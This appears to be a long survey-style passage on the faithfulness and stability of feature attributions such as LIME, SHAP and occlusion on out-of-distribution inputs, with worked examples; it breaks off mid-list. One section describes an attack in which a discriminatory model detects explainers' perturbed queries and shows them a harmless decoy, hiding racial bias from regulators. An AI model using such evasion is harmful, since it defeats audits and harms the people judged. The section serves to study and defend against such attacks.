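# Faithfulness and stability of feature attributions on shifted inputs

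## What feature attributions claim and what a shifted input is

A feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for how much it counted in a single prediction. These parts, called features, might be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph, or the columns of a loan application. Researchers developed attribution methods because the models that predict best, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many parameters for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction by inspecting them. Engineers use the scores to debug models, and companies use them to meet rules that require reasons for a decision.

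Researchers have mostly tested these methods on inputs that resemble the model's training data. Models in use also receive other inputs, and it is much less clear how far the scores can be trusted on those. To see why, we can start with a model whose scores nobody disputes.

### Scores for a linear model, and for one that multiplies

A made-up linear model predicts the price of a flat by starting at €100,000, adding €3,000 for each square metre and adding €20,000 if there is a park nearby. The flats in the data average 60 square metres, and 40% of them are near a park, so the average prediction is €288,000. For a flat of 50 square metres beside a park, the model predicts €270,000, which is €18,000 below the average. The area accounts for 3,000 × (50 − 60) = −€30,000 of this difference and the park for 20,000 × (1 − 0.4) = +€12,000, which add up to −€18,000.

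So a feature's score is its weight times its distance from a baseline, the reference value that stands for the feature's absence. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula with the average as the baseline, assuming that the features are independent. Their version appears to mistakenly use the model's intercept as the starting value to which the scores are added, which here would give €100,000 − €18,000 = €82,000. The starting value has to be the average prediction, as the derivation in the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* shows.

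Even in this example, the scores depend on the baseline. If the same flat is compared with one of 50 square metres and no park, the area scores zero and the park scores the full €20,000. Both sets of scores are correct for their respective baselines. For images and text, the choice of baseline is less natural than "the average flat". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a method called integrated gradients, suggests a black image for image models and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models.

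The linear case is easy because an extra square metre adds €3,000 to every flat, whatever its other features. If the model instead multiplies its inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the effect of one input depends on the value of the other, so neither has a fixed weight that could serve as its score. Suppose we want to explain the model's prediction of 1 at the point (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). Setting either feature back to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, so each seems responsible for the whole prediction and the scores add up to 2. Starting from the baseline and switching on one feature alone changes nothing, which would give each a score of 0. Adding the features in both possible orders and averaging what each contributes, which is the idea behind Shapley values, gives each a score of ½.

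In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this model to argue that attributions can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), for example, the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second feature now differs from the baseline. Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

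Sarpong and Commey go a little too far in concluding that when methods differ in such settings, their disagreement reflects the settings and not the model. In the flat-price model, resetting one feature, switching one feature on and averaging over orders all give the same scores as long as the baseline is fixed. Their scores then differ only when the model is nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the case. Disagreement among them therefore reflects a property of the model, though it does not settle which feature mattered more.

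Methods for nonlinear models fall into three families, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as follows:

- Removal methods hide or replace part of the input and record how the prediction changes.
- Gradient methods compute the slope of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the prediction would change if the feature changed very slightly.
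- Surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to imitate the complex model around the case, and take its coefficients as the scores.

The three families overlap. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, gets the data for its fit by removing features. Zhang and colleagues report a result by Han and colleagues that eight prominent methods, from all three families, amount to fitting a simple model in some neighbourhood of the case. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the misfit. So it matters a good deal whether the inputs in that neighbourhood resemble the model's training data.

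### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, whether or not the prediction is right. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and pointed out that an explanation can have either without the other. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because people may act on it.

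Suppose a company takes a classifier trained on film reviews, where "unpredictable" is usually praise, and applies it to car reviews. The classifier gives the sentence "The steering is unpredictable but the seats are comfortable" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "comfortable" lowers the probability only to 0.88, while deleting "unpredictable" lowers it to 0.50. An explanation that gives "comfortable" the top score looks plausible but is unfaithful. An explanation that gives "unpredictable" the top score looks absurd, since nobody wants unpredictable steering, but it accurately describes how the model reached a wrong prediction. It is also far more useful, because it exposes an association that the model learned from film reviews and misapplies to cars.

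Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse when the input is strange. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, write that an explanation of the label "cat" should highlight ears and whiskers even when the picture is of a dog. This would make the explanation plausible, but if the model called the dog a cat because of the sofa it was lying on, a faithful explanation has to highlight the sofa. When an attribution map scatters over the background of an unfamiliar picture, the map alone cannot show whether it is a bad explanation or a good explanation of a model that relied on the background.

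The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on stand-ins that may capture different things. A computer can log every multiplication in a network, but there is no agreed way to turn those multiplications into one score per word. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the rival tests all check the explanation's claim about the model against the model's outputs at the case being explained and at a set of comparison points. The tests differ in how they do this, including which comparison points they use. The paper also argues that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim, such as "The park added €12,000 relative to the average flat" rather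 than "The park was important".

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the model's random seed or the data change slightly. Max-sensitivity, a common measure in Sarpong and Commey's survey, is the largest change in the scores across all inputs within a chosen distance of the original. A stricter requirement is that the scores never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

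An attribution method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. Instability is also not always a fault of the method, because if a tiny change in the input makes the model rely on different words, a faithful explanation has to change too. Stability is therefore most informative when the model's behaviour has stayed about the same. If "comfy" replaces "comfortable" in the car review and the model treats the two words alike, the scores should hardly change.

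### Three kinds of shifted input

A shifted input is a real case that comes from a different distribution than the training data, usually called out-of-distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise using the term for any difference in distribution, because researchers can then mistake progress on certain kinds of data for general progress. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly criticise the standard test sets for detecting unfamiliar images as "arbitrarily different from training data".

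Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of shifted data. Gupta and colleagues tested attributions on three of them, leaving out synthetic data, and their bird classifier provides an example of each. It was trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Someone alters ordinary cases in a definite way | The same bird photographs with added noise or rotation |
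| Related | The cases resemble the training data but come from another source or setting | Photographs from NABirds, a different collection with 555 species |
| Complementary | The cases lie outside what the training data cover | Pictures from 50 non-animal categories, sweet peppers among them |

The kind of shift depends on how two datasets relate. Gupta and colleagues took the non-animal pictures from CIFAR-100, a general image collection, for one experiment. In a second experiment, with a model for detecting everyday objects, they used CIFAR-100 again as the related data. One input can also combine more than one kind of shift. CIFAR-100 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier given a picture of a sweet pepper from that collection receives both an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar resolution.

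Complementary data differ from other shifted inputs in that none of the classifier's possible outputs is correct. A rotated sparrow is still a sparrow, so the prediction can be right or wrong, but a classifier limited to bird species has no correct label for a pepper. It will still predict a species, and an attribution method will still return scores for that prediction. Those scores can even be faithful, if they accurately describe why the pepper's pixels pushed the output towards "cardinal".

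Shift does not always make predictions much worse. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT, a 2018 language model that many researchers adapted for classification, on one set of reviews and tested it on others without retraining. These are related shifts in Farquhar and Gal's sense. They measured performance by the F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly assigned and missed labels and has a maximum of 100. A model trained on single sentences from film reviews scored 90.1 on more of the same, 84.3 on full-length film reviews and 87.9 on Yelp reviews. A model trained on full-length film reviews scored 91.1 on more of the same and 91.0 on Yelp reviews. One trained on Amazon reviews of digital music dropped from 70.6 to 61.2 on reviews of musical instruments, although those two subjects seem closer than films and Yelp reviews.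 So it is hard to guess from a description of the data how much a shift will lower performance.

### Confidence on shifted inputs

Classifiers usually attach a probability to each answer, and it would be useful if people could use it to spot unfamiliar cases. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bird classifier gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 ordinary photographs and gets 900 right, so it is well calibrated at that level. On 1,000 photographs from another continent, it still gives 90% each time but gets only 650 right, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If its confidence had also fallen to 65%, it would have stayed calibrated despite being less accurate. The F1 scores above therefore don't measure calibration.

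Calibration is also a property of a group of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. An attribution explains only one prediction, so testing whether explanations and confidence fail on the same cases requires a measure of uncertainty for each case.

The usual candidate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data near the input. Researchers often estimate it by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose five bird classifiers, identical except for their random seeds, give a photograph probabilities of 0.92, 0.35, 0.81, 0.15 and 0.60 of being a sparrow. The average is about 0.57, but the spread suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If all five had given 0.57, the average would be the same, but the lack of spread would indicate that the photograph itself is ambiguous, perhaps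 because it is blurred. Gupta and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as limited knowledge of the model's parameters. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because where data are scarce, many parameter settings fit the training set equally well but give different predictions. They avoid training several models by adding random noise to the weights of one.

However, models that learned from the same data can share the same blind spot, so low disagreement between them is only weak reassurance, even though high disagreement is a reason to worry. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs cannot be expected to recognise that a picture shows neither, and may confidently misclassify an airplane.

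### Shifted cases and perturbed inputs

Attribution methods can also create unfamiliar inputs, even when the case itself is ordinary. A perturbed input is an altered copy of a case that a method or a test makes to query the model. If a method replaces the area of a five-bedroom flat with that of a randomly chosen flat, the model may have to price five bedrooms in 20 square metres. The *Shapley Values* chapter compares such composites to Frankenstein's monster. Similarly, a photograph of a sparrow with a grey square covering its head resembles no photograph in the training set.

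The multiplying model f shows why this matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the training data, a variation that Sarpong and Commey also consider. The averaging method queries the model at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur in the data. Now take a second model, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁², which ignores x₂. The two models give identical predictions whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, so no amount of data like this could distinguish them, and two training runs might well produce one of each. Yet the scores at (1, 1) are ½ and ½ for f, and 1 and 0 for g. The scores differ only because the models behave differently at points that never occur in the data.

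Both sets of scores are faithful, since g does ignore its second input, so this result does not prove that the scores are artefacts. If a shifted case at (1, 0) arrives, f will predict 0 and g will predict 1, so the prediction will depend on the behaviour that the perturbed inputs probed. Queries away from the data can therefore reveal behaviour that ordinary test cases do not. But they can equally well pick up accidents of training at points that no future case will come near, such as an image of a sparrow with a grey square in place of its head.

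On a shifted case, the method starts from an input that is already unfamiliar to the model and alters it further, which makes a change in the prediction hard to interpret. The prediction may have changed because the model relied on the removed part, or only because the altered copy is even less familiar. The alteration can also make the input more familiar. Removing "steering" from the car review leaves text that could almost be about a film, so part of any change in the prediction comes from the text becoming more like the model's training data.

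*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that dictionaries, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of learned directions, generally lose faithfulness on shifted inputs. The shift changes which directions the network uses, while the dictionary still reflects the old ones. This gives some reason for pessimism about feature attributions, but the mechanism does not carry over directly, because attributions such as gradients are computed anew for each input, without a dictionary.

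Several attribution methods guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction on the input and its prediction at the baseline. This guarantee holds on shifted inputs too, but it is not evidence that the individual scores are informative. The open questions are whether each score still describes the model's computation on a shifted input, whether it stays stable under small changes, and whether the model's confidence indicates when a score fails in either way.

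## Removing features from an input

Most models cannot take an input with a part missing. An image classifier built for 50,176 pixels needs a value for each one, so a method that removes some pixels has to replace them with other values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, including the widely used occlusion, LIME and Shapley values. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they turn the results into scores.

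### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the output changed. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the full procedure, in which the square moves over the whole image at a fixed step and the changes form a heat map. A 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224-pixel image has 13 positions in each direction, so the model has to classify 169 altered copies.

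For text, we can delete one word at a time. In the previous section's car review, the classifier's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.50 without "unpredictable" and to 0.88 without "comfortable", so the occlusion scores are 0.40 and 0.02. But changing one part at a time misses parts that can stand in for each other. If either of two words is enough for a positive prediction, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

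LIME removes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to explain any classifier, whatever its internal structure. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words. For a table of numbers, it adds random noise to every column.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
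4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few non-zero coefficients, to the predictions. The coefficients are the scores.

LIME fits the linear model g that minimises Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g), where f is the model being explained, x′ runs over the altered copies of the input, π is the similarity weight and Ω is a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients.

Suppose the classifier gives the car review 0.46 when both words are missing. If all four versions of the sentence count equally and we ignore the penalty, the coefficients are 0.41 for "unpredictable" and 0.03 for "comfortable". Each coefficient is the average of the word's effect when the other word is present and its effect when the other word is absent. With more words, LIME has to sample the copies at random, so every run draws a different set. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "unstable by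 design" for this reason.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Let N be the set of all n features, S a subset of it, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in the set S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. With two features, every weight is ½, so "unpredictable" gets ½(0.88 − 0.46) + ½(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.41 and "comfortable" gets 0.03. These values happen to equal the LIME coefficients. They add up to 0.44, the difference in output between the full sentence and the sentence without either word.

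The formula requires v for every subset, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. The weights make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed v (the function that assigns a value to each subset of features), SHAP scores are the only ones in their class with certain desirable properties. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that researchers define v in many different ways and get very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

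### Interventional and conditional removal

Defining v(S) requires choosing values to replace the features outside S. Interventional removal draws these values independently of the kept features, while conditional removal draws values that are likely given the kept features. The earlier composite of five bedrooms in 20 square metres came from interventional removal. Conditional removal would have inserted the area of another five-bedroom flat.

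If R stands for the removed features and x_S for the case's own values of the kept ones, the two value functions are:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from its overall distribution in the data.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn only from cases that share the kept values.

Conditional and interventional removal give the same result when the features are independent. A fixed baseline is a special case of interventional removal in which the replacement is always the same value.

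Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent, which made the actual calculation interventional. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this assumption can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and extended the method to dependent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP should have been defined with interventional removal in the first place, so attempts to improve it by accounting for dependence were making it worse.

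You cannot always tell from a method's name which kind of removal it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classifies TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, as conditional. But in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), TreeSHAP's scores for a random forest roughly followed the interventional ones.

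### Two models that agree on all the training data

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 0 in half the training cases and both 1 in the other half. The models f = x₁ and k = 11x₁ − 10x₂ then give the same prediction on every case. Janzing and colleagues use f with these data as their main example, and k is a more extreme example.

We start with the ordinary case (1, 1) and a fixed baseline of (0, 0). For k, the four values are v(∅) = k(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = k(1, 0) = 11, v({2}) = k(0, 1) = −10 and v({1, 2}) = k(1, 1) = 1. The score of x₁ is ½(11 − 0) + ½(1 + 10) = 11, and the score of x₂ is ½(−10 − 0) + ½(1 − 11) = −10. The same calculation for f gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

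Under conditional removal, if one feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too. So v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are all 1, while v(∅) is the average prediction, 0.5. Each feature's score is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The scores are the same for both models because the calculation only uses their predictions at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where they agree.

Now the input shifts to (1, 0), a combination that never occurred in training. Model f still predicts 1, but k predicts 11. The table gives all the scores, with the conditional ones computed from the training data. It also includes interventional removal averaged over the training data, because it starts from the same value as conditional removal, 0.5.

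| Input | Model | Prediction | Interventional, baseline (0, 0) | Interventional, training average | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | f | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 1) | k | 1 | (11, −10) | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | f | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) |
| (1, 0) | k | 11 | (11, 0) | (5.5, 5) | (5.75, 4.75) |

For k at (1, 0), the attributions are (11, 0) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (5.75, 4.75) with conditional removal. Most of this difference comes from the baseline. x₂ is 0 in both the input and the first baseline, so it scores 0. But it is half a unit below the training average, and k falls by 10 for every unit of x₂, so measuring from the average gives x₂ a score of 5. When both methods use the training average as the baseline, their scores differ by only 0.25 per feature.

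The conditional calculation makes its mistake in an intermediate step, where it sets v({1}) to 1 because x₁ = 1 always came with x₂ = 1 in the old data. But the input we are explaining has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination with probability zero under the old distribution. For k, the mistake is small compared with the other numbers. For f, it is easy to see, because x₂ gets a score of −0.25 even though f ignores it.

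I think what the scores showed before the shift matters more. At (1, 1), k's use of x₂ seemed irrelevant because no training case could reveal it and the two models had identical conditional scores. After one feature changes, that use of x₂ determines whether the prediction is 1 or 11. Interventional scores of 11 and −10 would have been a useful warning, even though they look bizarre for a prediction of 1.

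### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal on causal grounds. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we should set its value and leave the others as they were, as in any experiment. Conditional removal also changes what we assume about the other inputs, which is why x₂ gets a score of 0.25 from a model that never uses it. I find this argument convincing if the aim is to describe the model's computation.

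Their experiments compared both kinds of Shapley value with the known contributions in linear models, which are each feature's weight times its difference from its average. The interventional values came closer, but this adds little evidence in their favor. For a linear model, that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the comparison could hardly have come out differently.

Frye and colleagues object that interventional removal is not a controlled experiment, because the altered copies lie where nothing in training constrained the model and its output could be almost anything. To demonstrate this, they generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy,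 and they counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features got the five highest scores. With very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level, two-thirds were. Conditional removal did far better at every noise level.

This is the best evidence for conditional removal on unusual inputs, because outliers break correlations that hold almost everywhere else, as our input (1, 0) does. However, the experiment favoured conditional removal in two ways. First, the data contained outliers, and Frye and colleagues sampled replacements from the exact formulas that had generated the data, so the conditional distribution already covered the kind of case they wanted to explain. It often would not cover a shifted input. Second, they judged the explanations by how the data had been generated, without checking which features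 the detector used. The detector could in principle have caught the outliers by relying mostly on some of the other fifteen features, since the mismatch between the two groups is what identifies an outlier.

Their second argument concerns discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the people in the data. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, while its conditional scores stayed close to the original's. The zero could falsely reassure a regulator who wants to know whether women get lower predictions than men, because the model can presumably infer sex from the other columns.

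A defender of interventional removal can answer that the zero is correct, since changing only the sex column no longer changes the prediction. I think both sides are right, but about different questions. Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, its conditional scores depend only on how well the features predict the label. In that case the scores describe the data, and any other model that predicted equally well would get the same ones. This is helpful for studying incomes, but we cannot use the scores to learn how a particular model works.

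In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show how ordinary training produces models like k. They study permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among all the cases and measures how much worse the model predicts. This is interventional removal applied to a whole dataset. They point out that testing the importance of pregnancy this way would require predictions about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

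In one simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such cases. The forests learned to ignore x₂ close to the data. But there were almost no data where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, so each tree predicted the average outcome of a group of training cases that resembled the input in one feature or the other. The forests' predictions therefore depended on x₂ there, which raised x₂'s permutation importance. In another simulation with ten features, two correlated features ranked above three others with the same true weight in both forests and neural networks.

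Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation is misleading and recommend conditional replacement or retraining the model without the feature. They are right if the goal is to find out what drives the outcome. But the importance given to x₂ accurately describes the forest, whose predictions do depend on x₂ in those regions. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) continues this work with three ways of restricting the permutations. It reports that they are dramatically better at identifying the variables that generated the data, which is again a test of truth to the data.

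Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional removal a catch-22. Interventional removal depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. Conditional removal needs up to 2ⁿ different distributions for n features, so in practice we have to build another model to approximate them. The conditional scores also depend on which features we list. In a small example of their proof, A and B are independent coin flips and the model multiplies them. When both are 1, each scores 0.375. If the dataset also contains C, an exact copy of B, the predictions don't change, but A scores 0.417 while B and C score 0.167 each, so A seems more important than B and C combined.

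In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on their purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional scores determined the order. In a second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores found more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes that the model had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

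I agree with their conclusion, but the loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear model like theirs, the interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average, so it was bound to do well on this test. A real applicant cannot change one feature in isolation, since paying off a loan affects both savings and total debt. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional scores. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

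They add that there would be no dispute if the features were independent. Other problems with Shapley values would remain. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, they all get equal scores, however much their values differ. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of true-or-false inputs, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one. It calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction.

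### How a shifted input changes the balance

For ordinary cases, the best objection to interventional removal is that it relies on predictions for inputs the model would not normally receive. The objection is weaker under shift, because the model can then receive such inputs. If one of Hooker and Mentch's forests receives a case with a high x₁ and a low x₂, its prediction will partly depend on x₂, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that.

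The income models are a similar case. If the labour market changes and the other columns predict a person's sex less accurately, the two models' predictions will probably diverge, because the original model still uses the sex column and the altered one does not. Interventional scores already differed between the models before the change, while conditional scores were similar for both. Conditional scores are still more informative about who gets lower predictions today.

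Interventional removal can also create unfamiliar inputs when the original input is shifted. In the two-feature example, the only unfamiliar input it needed was (1, 0) itself, but with more features it combines values from the shifted input with values from the training data. Suppose a model trained on city flats has to price a farmhouse of 300 square metres, 40 kilometres from the nearest station. Removing the distance produces a 300-square-metre farmhouse in the city centre, which resembles neither the flats nor other farmhouses. The prediction for it shows how the model behaves on that input, but this behaviour may never matter to a buyer.

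Conditional removal is supposed to avoid this, but it depends on which areas are likely for a farmhouse 40 kilometres from a station. The training data contain no such home, so the extra model that approximates the conditional distribution has to extrapolate. With plenty of data on farmhouses, we could estimate the distribution again. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent in the new data and each is still 1 half the time, both methods give (5.5, 5) for k at (1, 0). But the first shifted cases usually arrive before there are enough data to re-estimate the distribution.

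Interventional removal with a stated baseline seems like the better default for explaining a prediction on a shifted input. Conditional scores from old data can still show how the input departs from what used to be normal. It also helps to train the model several times and compare the scores. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data from the same source, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. If the interventional scores vary just as much, they may be faithful to each network but reflect mostly random variation in its training.

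Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep interventional queries but try to give less weight to unfamiliar images. They multiply the model's predicted probability for each altered image by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well that image fits the training data. They report clear improvements for occlusion, for LIME and for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image. However, the estimate is scaled so that the original image always gets a 1 and a completely grey one gets a 0. A sweet pepper shown to a bird classifier therefore counts as fully familiar, as does any altered copy that looks at least as much like a bird as the original does.

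### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

Removal methods depend on how the model treats altered copies, so a dishonest developer can exploit them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and has to let a regulator query it. The company trains a second model to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP make. The system then applies the discriminatory rule to records that look real and a harmless rule, based on a decoy feature, to records that look altered.

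This only works if the copies are recognisable. Hooker and Mentch had written that LIME does not suffer from extrapolation, because it uses the model's behaviour close to the data. Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. When they reduced the records and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions, the two groups still had clearly different distributions.

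They then built the most biased classifiers possible. The one for COMPAS predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else. They did the same with race in a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities, and with gender in a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows the results on held-out cases with one decoy. "Hidden" means the attack moved the top score away from race or gender. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as the biased rule.

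| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME failed only in 9% of the German cases, and the models built for it agreed with the biased rule on every held-out case in all three datasets. The attack on SHAP was less successful. Whenever the model departed from the biased rule, the detector must have mistaken a real record for an altered one. This happened in at least a quarter of the cases in the communities data, so the model that hid its bias perfectly was also considerably less biased. With two decoys, race lost the top position in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator who ran both would have caught them.

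Later work showed that a developer does not need a detector. Frye and colleagues used a simple training penalty to get their income model's score of zero for sex, and they cite a similar result by Dimanov and colleagues for gender. Conditional removal is a natural defence against a detector because it tries to make copies that are hard to tell from real records. Slack and colleagues found that race remained the top-ranked feature when the detector was poor. LIME was fooled once the detector's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8, and SHAP began to be fooled at around 0.45. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to defend both methods against the same attack, so researchers evidently did not consider the problem solved.

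A detector trained on Florida defendants may well classify real defendants from another state as altered copies, and the system would then apply the harmless rule to them. An explanation that names the decoy would be faithful in those cases. The regulator could therefore get accurate explanations for thousands of real people and still approve a model that discriminates against every African-American defendant in Florida. An audit has to use records from the population on which the model will be used.

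## Choosing what takes a removed feature's place

The usual replacements for a removed word or image patch are a mask token, a vector of zeros, a black or grey square, a blurred patch, or new content from a generative model. The replacement should carry no information about the removed part and add none of its own. An ordinary model is not trained on most of these replacements, so nobody can be sure how it will respond.

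### Why a mask token is not neutral

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores based on such replacements depend on things readers don't expect an explanation to report. Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To explain the label of "wonderful", the method replaces the word with a mask token and measures how much the prediction changes. Since each input is a single word, every masked input is the same lone mask token, which never occurs in the dictionary.

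Suppose three models trained with different random seeds all give "wonderful" a 0.98 probability of being positive. They give the mask token 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, because nothing in the training data determined that probability. The word's score is the difference, so it is 0.08, 0.38 or 0.78, even though all three models learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues call such scores socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. These scores mostly reflect the random seed and the model's prior (the tendencies that come from its design and training settings), while people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

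Hase and colleagues concede that for one fixed model, replacing the feature unambiguously caused the change in prediction, despite earlier critics' objection that we cannot tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input is to blame when a model does worse on altered inputs. A model that had seen mask tokens in training might have answered differently, but it would be a different model. The drop in confidence is real, and 0.08, 0.38 and 0.78 can each be faithful to the model they came from.

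Social alignment and faithfulness are separate standards, and on a shifted input they can conflict. Suppose the dictionary doesn't contain "sluggish", and the three models give the word 0.30, 0.70 and 0.50. The prediction itself then depends on the seed, and a faithful explanation of the 0.70 has to reflect that, even though readers wouldn't expect it.

### Five replacements on the same sentences

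Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words:

- Mask token: put the special token in the word's place.
- Attention mask: stop the rest of the network from reading the word, but keep its position.
- Zero vector: replace the numbers that represent the word with zeros.
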